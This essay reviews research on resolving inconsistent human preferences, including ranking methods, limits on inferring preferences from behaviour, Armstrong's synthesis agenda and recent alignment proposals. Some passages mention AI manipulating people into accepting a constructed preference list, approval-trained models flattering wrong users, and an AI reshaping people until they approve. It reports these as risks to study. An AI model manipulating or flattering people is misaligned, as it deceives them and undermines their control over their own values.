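Experimenters can avoid pressing a rule on people by not mentioning one. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked people how they would invest for retirement, describing the same decision in several ways that should get the same answer from anyone who follows the axioms of expected utility. People whose answers differed saw them together, with an explanation of the inconsistency, and could change them over several rounds. According to Herweg and colleagues, people who saw the two descriptions side by side changed their answers, on average, in the direction the independence axiom requires.

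Breig and Feldman had people divide a budget between risky prospects, then showed them their earlier decisions and let them revise. Experiments of this kind have generally found that people's choices become more consistent with expected utility when they revise them. Pressure to agree with the experimenter is an unlikely explanation, since nobody told the participants what would count as consistent. But as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, it is then unclear why the second choice should count for more than the first. Someone who changes an answer without knowing about any conflict may have corrected a mistake, or may feel differently the second time.

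A conversation might help people to work out what they want before they answer. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system in which a language model interviews a person about how an AI agent should behave. Twenty-one participants judged whether an agent gathering apples on a small grid was being respectful to the other agents, and nine others decided what a self-driving car should do when somebody was bound to get hurt. The interview went roughly like this:

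1. The person commented on a varied set of examples.
2. The model guessed which features mattered to them and suggested others they might consider.
3. The person explained why these features did or did not matter.
4. The model asked about further examples where it was least sure what the person would say.

Each participant then judged 50 new cases, and Blair and colleagues measured how accurately a language model given the conversation could predict those judgements. It was 9–12% more accurate than a similar model given the person's comments on examples but no reflective conversation. This is useful for an AI that has to anticipate what someone will approve of, but it doesn't show whether the conversation made anyone more consistent. Participants judged the 50 cases only after the conversation, so there were no earlier judgements to compare, and a model could accurately predict someone's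 preferences even if they were circular.

### Half a minute of reflection

An ideal advisor has as long as it needs, but people in these experiments decide quickly. In the online experiment on independence, people who changed their choices to fit the axiom took 28 seconds on average to make their first click, and people who dropped the axiom took 41. Given a month, a person who kept a cycle after half a minute's thought might give it up, and a person who gave it up might return to it after reading Baumann's defence of Fred.

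Tiredness also affects the results. In one version of the Ohio experiment, students had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to a rule. They picked more rules and so had more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Many of them had probably stopped caring by then, so an unresolved conflict isn't good evidence that someone has thought about it and prefers to live with it.

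Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. The students earned about $14 each, half of it for turning up. They might not have bothered to correct a mistake, or they might have given up a choice that they would have defended if it had mattered more. A student who switched lotteries for the sake of consistency gave up almost nothing, whereas Sophie, whose preferences among physics, philosophy and political science form a cycle, would have to give up a preference about how to spend several years.

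### An inner rational agent

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not maintain it once they understood what the rule and their choices implied. By this definition, many of their students had made mistakes. But people can become consistent without finding out what they wanted all along. One participant in the online experiment said that the choices that broke the rule were the ones they had found hardest, and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. This person may have had no firm preference in those cases and used the rule to settle them.

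With circular preferences, as with Fred's lunches, the rule doesn't determine which choice to change. An experimenter could learn more by showing people the same cycle on several days, with the choices in a different order each time. If someone always gave up the same preference, that would be some evidence that they had held it less firmly than the other two. If the preference they gave up depended on the order, the procedure would be creating their ranking.

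An inconsistent person may have no consistent underlying preferences to discover. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticised attempts to work out what people would choose without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. They complained that economists imagine a consistent agent inside each inconsistent person.

Their example is Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when fruit is at the front. If Joe had full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control, he would know that the display affected him, but he might still fancy whatever was at the front. This need not involve any error in reasoning, so correcting his errors might not leave him with a single preference between cake and fruit.

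Defenders of correcting people's preferences, such as Fumagalli, reply that they don't need to assume an inner agent. Nielsen and Rehbeck take no view on what causes mistakes, and rely on each person's own verdict after seeing the conflict. They think helping people follow rules they accept can lead them to decide better by their own standards, and they ask whether a retirement adviser could improve a client's pension this way.

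Relying on people's own verdicts works well for slips. When a student who wants transitive preferences makes circular choices through inattention and then corrects them, the student has recognised a mistake. We can say this without assuming an inner self who knew the right answer from the start. People's verdicts help less with Joe's choice between cake and fruit. He may sincerely want a stable preference between the two, but that wish gives him no reason to choose one over the other.

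## Methods for turning inconsistent preferences into one ordering, 2011 to 2026

Someone who wants consistent preferences but can't decide which one to give up could use a calculation to choose. In Yudkowsky's example, a person prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Suppose they would pay 3 cents to swap pineapple for onions, 2 cents to swap mushrooms for pineapple, and 1 cent to swap onions for mushrooms. These amounts measure how strong each preference is.

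### Repairing one cycle

The simplest repair is to reverse the weakest preference. The person then prefers onions to mushrooms, and the ranking becomes onions, pineapple, mushrooms. They give up only a preference worth a cent to them.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, which came out in its final form in 2011, proposed a different method. It gives each topping a score, s, and makes the differences between the scores match the strengths of the preferences as closely as possible. For the three toppings, this means choosing the scores that minimise

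(s_onions − s_pineapple − 3)² + (s_pineapple − s_mushrooms − 2)² + (s_mushrooms − s_onions − 1)².

If the person has compared every pair, there is a shortcut. We add up the margins by which a topping wins, subtract the margins by which it loses, and divide by the number of toppings:

| Topping | Wins by | Loses by | Net | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onions | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Pineapple | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1/3 |
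| Mushrooms | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1/3 |

Onions come first again, but pineapple and mushrooms tie, even though the person would pay 2 cents to have pineapple instead of mushrooms.

This least-squares method also shows how well the scores fit the person's preferences. Onions beat pineapple by 1 in the scores, but the person preferred onions by 3. The other two preferences are also 2 stronger than the scores imply. The squares of the original strengths add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the squares of the differences add up to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so about 86% of the total is circular. Jiang and colleagues wrote that when this remainder is large, the data may have no reasonable ranking, so the case for putting onions first is weak.

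Neither method ranks one topping above the others if each preference is worth a penny, as in the money pump. Reversing any one of the three preferences would remove the inconsistency, so there are three equally good rankings, each with a different topping first. The least-squares method gives every topping a score of zero.

The two methods can also disagree. Suppose the cook adds olives to the menu, and the person prefers pineapple to olives by 6 cents, and onions and mushrooms to olives by 1 cent each. Reversing the weakest preference in the cycle still puts onions first. The least-squares method now puts pineapple first, with a score of 1.25 to 0.75 for onions, although the person doesn't want olives and still prefers onions to pineapple by 3 cents.

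This makes sense if preferences track how good the toppings are. Each comparison is then a slightly unreliable measurement, and pineapple's big win over olives is further evidence that pineapple is good. It makes less sense if preferences are what make something good for a person, because then there is no hidden quality for the comparison with olives to measure.

A problem with both methods is that the strength of a preference doesn't show whether it rests on a mistake. On Baumann's numbers, Fred's weakest preference is for pizza over saltimbocca, and both methods overrule it, ranking saltimbocca first, then spaghetti, then pizza. But suppose Fred thinks it over and decides that he was wrong to treat $2 as negligible, and that it matters half as much as $4. The extra price of each more expensive dish then counts about 0.4 against it, while the improvement in taste counts only 0.3 in its favour,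 so pizza comes first and saltimbocca last. The preference that both methods overrule was the only one in which Fred had given weight to the difference in price.

### Repairing many preferences at once

With more options, the cycles can overlap. We can draw a dot for each option and, for each pair, an arrow from the preferred option to the other. The problem is then to find the fewest arrows to reverse so that no cycle remains. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without its running time growing explosively. Three toppings can be ranked in 6 ways, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion. The least-squares method avoids this difficulty because a computer can carry it out quickly even with many options.

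*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, a forum post, applies both approaches to preferences that have gaps as well as cycles. Adding or deleting an arrow counts as one edit, so reversing an arrow counts as two. A computer search covered every possible pattern of preferences among up to five options and counted, for each, the consistent rankings that needed the fewest edits. On average there were 2.6 such rankings for three options and 9.4 for five. Fewer than one in ten of the five-option patterns had a single best ranking. Most of these patterns probably never occur in real people, so the averages don't show how often an actual person's preferences would have several equally good rankings.

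Someone might have consistent preferences about fruit and about dairy products but not about food in general. Ideally, a repair would leave the consistent parts unchanged, but neither method always does. Suppose someone has twenty groups of three dishes, has cyclic preferences within each group, and prefers everything in one group to everything in the next. A ranking can match at most two of the three preferences within each group. We would need more than 3,300 rankings to preserve every consistent part of this person's preferences in at least one of them.

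Repairs more reliably preserve preferences between whole groups of options. The forum post proves that if someone prefers everything in one group to everything outside it, a repair that makes the fewest possible edits keeps that preference. The author conjectured that the least-squares method does too, and found no exception after checking every pattern of up to five options and random samples with up to thirteen. For example, if someone prefers every safe pizza to every poisoned one, a repair that makes the fewest edits may put any safe topping first, but it won't put a poisoned pizza above a safe one.

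Jiang and colleagues gave a similar example. Gourmets may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them may prefer the expensive foods to the cheap ones. The ranking is then trustworthy only on a coarse scale.

A long cycle can leave no groups to separate. Suppose Quinn's self-torturer has compared only neighbouring settings and the two ends of the dial. He prefers each setting to the one below it with a strength of 1, and prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000 with a strength of 10. His thousand weakest preferences are equally weak, so we could reverse any one of them to break the cycle. Reversing his preference for setting 301 over setting 300 makes 300 the best place to stop, and reversing a different one would make a different setting best. The least-squares method puts setting 0 first and gives every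 further step a slightly lower score, which means he should never take any money. Quinn thought he should stop at some reasonable point in between, but neither method identifies such a point.

The forum post reports finding no satisfactory way to repair preferences among lotteries. We can't describe Allais's choices by giving each pair of prizes a strength of preference, because whether someone chooses the larger prize also depends on the odds.

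### Telling a goal from a mistake

These methods all start from a list of preferences. Someone who sees only a person's behaviour has to work out that list first, but behaviour depends both on what the person wants and on how well they pursue it. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected it to be hard to extract a utility function even from an accurate model of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that we can't infer what someone wants from their behaviour, even if we assume that the simplest explanation is right.

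They divided a person into two parts. The reward function, R, says how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and errors. If π is the person's behaviour, then

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know π perfectly, so the observer can already predict what the person would do in any situation. The observer still has to work out p and R, which is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are. For example, at least four explanations fit the thirsty person who reaches for the glass of bleach:

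| What the person wants | How they plan |
|---|---|
| Water | Sensibly, but with a false belief about the glass |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what they do | As badly as possible |
| Nothing in particular | They would act this way whatever they wanted |

Suppose we give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A perfect planner, which always takes the most rewarding action, will then behave exactly like the person. If we change the reward from 1 to −1 and have the planner take the least rewarding action, the behaviour is the same. So the person could be a perfect maximiser of one goal or a perfect minimiser of the opposite goal.

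The minimiser seems far-fetched, and we might hope to rule it out by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any explanation that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
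2. We can write the maximiser or the minimiser as a description of the behaviour plus a few lines of code.
3. So both are among the simplest explanations that fit.
4. We can also turn the sensible explanation into its opposite, on which the person wants to avoid water and plans backwards, by adding two minus signs.
5. So the sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

The last step is the most serious problem, because even an observer who had found the right explanation could not use simplicity to choose between it and its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured, with reasons but no proof, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the maximiser. It has to specify every bias exactly, including how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is smaller for wine.

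The argument assumes a programming language in which basic operations are short to write. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation was a single character, but they would first need to know the right explanation.

Circular preferences have the same problem on a smaller scale. An observer could suppose that the pizza eater likes onions best and chooses mushrooms over onions by mistake. But the observer could equally suppose that the eater likes pineapple or mushrooms best and makes a different mistake, or that the eater makes no mistake at all. Watching for longer won't help if the observer already knows what the eater would choose every time.

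People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and called these normative assumptions. A weak one, such as that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random, rules out the minimiser. The forum post describes work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who assumed that people give too much weight to immediate rewards and have some false beliefs. Their program inferred the preferences of simulated agents with these faults, and its answers were similar to those of human judges. So the inference can work if we know what kind of error to look for, but we don't know whether Fred is making an error at all.

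### Armstrong's plan for a synthesis

Armstrong proposed a set of such assumptions in a research agenda in 2019. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode, describes the plan as leaving most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI, while people supply the right assumptions and method. His main assumption was that preferences are in people's mental models of the world and not in their behaviour. When someone thinks "I wish I were rich", they compare two situations that differ in one respect, and Armstrong chose to count that comparison as a partial preference. The AI would build a utility function from many of these:

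1. It works out what partial preferences the person has at about one time. It may ask short hypothetical questions, but not long ones that could lead the person to form new preferences.
2. It groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to situations the person hasn't thought about.
3. It gives each group a weight according to how strongly the person feels, with less weight for extreme and unfamiliar situations.
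4. It adjusts the weights to reflect the person's preferences about their own preferences.
5. It adds everything up.

If someone wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected, the AI would count happiness and respect among their preferences. If they were deluded about what the relationship would be like, the AI would steer them away from it. But Armstrong didn't want to idealise people any further than they wanted, so a selfish person's utility function would be selfish unless they wished to be less selfish.

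Preferences about preferences, which Armstrong called meta-preferences, matter most at the fourth step. Carlsmith's Harriet wants her co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't. Suppose that desire has a weight of 5, and her wish for her colleagues to do well has a weight of 4. If she strongly wants to be rid of the desire, the AI might cut its weight to 2, and the kinder wish would outweigh it. If she only vaguely wants this, the AI might cut the weight to 4.5, and the desire would still outweigh the kinder wish. This is a reasonable answer to Carlsmith's question about why meta-preferences should have priority. On Armstrong's plan they don't automatically have it, because how much they count depends on how strongly the person holds them.

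The last step, like Pettigrew's weighted sum, gives every option a total, so the result can't contain a cycle. If the pizza eater's cycle came from judging each pair by a different quality, such as sweetness or the effect on their breath, the AI would score all three toppings on every quality and add up the scores. To do this, it would have to decide how much sweetness makes up for bad breath, which the person may never have considered. Armstrong hoped to learn this from the trade-offs people make in their own thinking, but where they make none, the AI would have to choose how much weight to give each quality.

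He accepted that his method would construct a utility function rather than discover an existing one. He wanted a utility function mainly because he thought other kinds of preferences would be less stable over time. He also knew that there were many ways to carry out the synthesis, and hoped that all of them would avoid disasters, even if they differed in detail. That is a sensible aim for an AI, and the proof about groups of options gives it some support. But an ideal advisor theorist needs those details to determine whether Susan should enter the convent.

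Some preferences are about the synthesis itself. Many people would reject any list of their "true" preferences simply because a machine had produced it. Armstrong suggested involving people in building the list, and even considered letting the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting it if the result was safe enough. One reader replied that people who found out about the manipulation would trust the AI less. Another asked how an AI could extend a preference for happy experiences to every possible physical system when nobody knows which systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that existing machine learning couldn't do this.

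By 2022 Armstrong had left the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, co-founded a company called Aligned AI, and was working on a narrower problem. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, he described the core problem of AI safety as how to extend values from one context to another. Suppose we show an AI videos of happy people to teach it what we want. It might conclude that we want happy people, or that we want more videos. Armstrong wanted the AI to notice both possibilities and pursue both goals, instead of settling on the videos because they fit its training better. He discussed this work, by then called "concept extrapolation", in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

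Armstrong thought the new problem included almost all of his earlier ideas, since an AI that extended values well could more easily use the fragments of preference in people's mental models. This makes the new work part of the second step of his agenda. It doesn't settle how to weigh preferences that conflict in familiar situations. One reader of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* complained that he hadn't explained what new development made him so hopeful.

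### Idealised preferences in AI alignment, 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, reject improving a person's preferences until they form one consistent ranking. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a preference ordering doesn't record why someone prefers anything. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, her ordering looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. They also argue that the usual remedy of full information depends on value judgements from outside the person's preferences, because those preferences don't determine what counts as full information. Shemmer made a similar objection to defining the ideal advisor as benevolent.

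One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which represent people's reasons as well as their preferences. An AI assistant asked for health advice, for example, might find out that the person cares about vitality and joy more than about living as long as possible. Knowing people's reasons could also help resolve some cycles in their preferences. If Sophie prefers philosophy to political science only because she expects better teaching, and then learns that the teaching is equally good, she knows which preference to reconsider. But if she has a good reason for each preference in her cycle, recording those reasons explains the cycle but doesn't resolve it.

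Edelman and colleagues also rely on some idealisation. They want to tell whether someone has changed their values after reconsidering what matters or has drifted because of outside pressure, and they test for a reconsidered change partly by asking whether the person would endorse it on reflection. So they still have to say how much reflection is needed, and what to do if reflection could lead to different verdicts. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

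Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish without imposing one ideal of a good life. They leave the choice of goals to users and communities. A user could ask for a system that simply follows instructions, or authorise one that helps them live up to their longer-term aims. This is close to Carlsmith's view that the actual person has to choose which idealised self to listen to. Leaving the choice to Susan protects her from an AI that has decided she belongs in a convent, but she can authorise a system to pursue her longer-term aims only if she knows what they are.

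Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, keep an idealised target but put fixed limits on it. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest AI but give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. They cite studies in which models trained on human approval learned to agree with users who were wrong. They think it helps to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, but that people's existing opinions can still distort the answers. They therefore want developers to train AI to be competent, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no user's preferences can override.

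These limits would stop an AI from telling a patient that a treatment works better than it does, even if the lie made the patient more likely to take it. Such limits matter for ideal advisors too, because one who only wanted good results for someone might recommend believing something false. Within the limits, Kazeev and Phan leave conflicts between legitimate values to the user. An AI that followed their rules would tell Sophie the truth about her subjects without ranking them for her.

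All of these proposals are harder to carry out if talking to an AI changes what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form many of their preferences while they choose and interact. They cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their earlier preference was weak or uncertain. So if Sophie picks physics, she may come to prefer it just because she picked it. Other studies found that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. This is also a problem for the least-squares method, because the pizza eater's 3, 2 and 1 cents might have been different numbers if we had asked for ratings.

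Kanwal and Tran also cite experiments on the effects of technology. In one, with 689,003 Facebook users, altering what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed in their posts. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These experiments support the claim that software influences people, but they didn't test whether an AI can improve someone's preferences.

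Instead of aiming at a final set of preferences, Kanwal and Tran want to limit how an AI may change them along the way. They divide a person's preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, and measure how much these layers disagree at each moment. An AI may follow a plan only if the total disagreement stays within a limit:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε.

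Here D₀ is the disagreement at the start, D₁ the disagreement one step later, and so on. γ can make later disagreement count for less, and ε is the most disagreement the designers allow. They offer this limit as a starting point for further work. The limit would count against an AI that encouraged someone to work such long hours for their family that they never saw them. But it applies to conflict between layers, so it would miss a cycle that all the layers shared. If Fred's wants, goals, commitments and values all supported his circular preferences about lunch, the disagreement would be zero.

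Kanwal and Tran's second limit is that the person, looking back with their final preferences, must not reject what happened. Pettigrew's worry about nudges applies here, because an AI could pass this test by changing the person until they approved. For this reason, Kanwal and Tran want further safeguards against manipulation and false beliefs. These would rule out lies and pressure, but an honest conversation with an AI could still turn one possible Susan into a contented nun and another into a contented jazz singer.

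Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This resembles requiring all of Susan's informed selves to agree. Kanwal and Tran point out that doing nothing always passes, so an AI that followed the rule would probably do nothing much of the time. Such an AI would seldom help Susan, though it would also seldom make her life worse by any of her possible standards.
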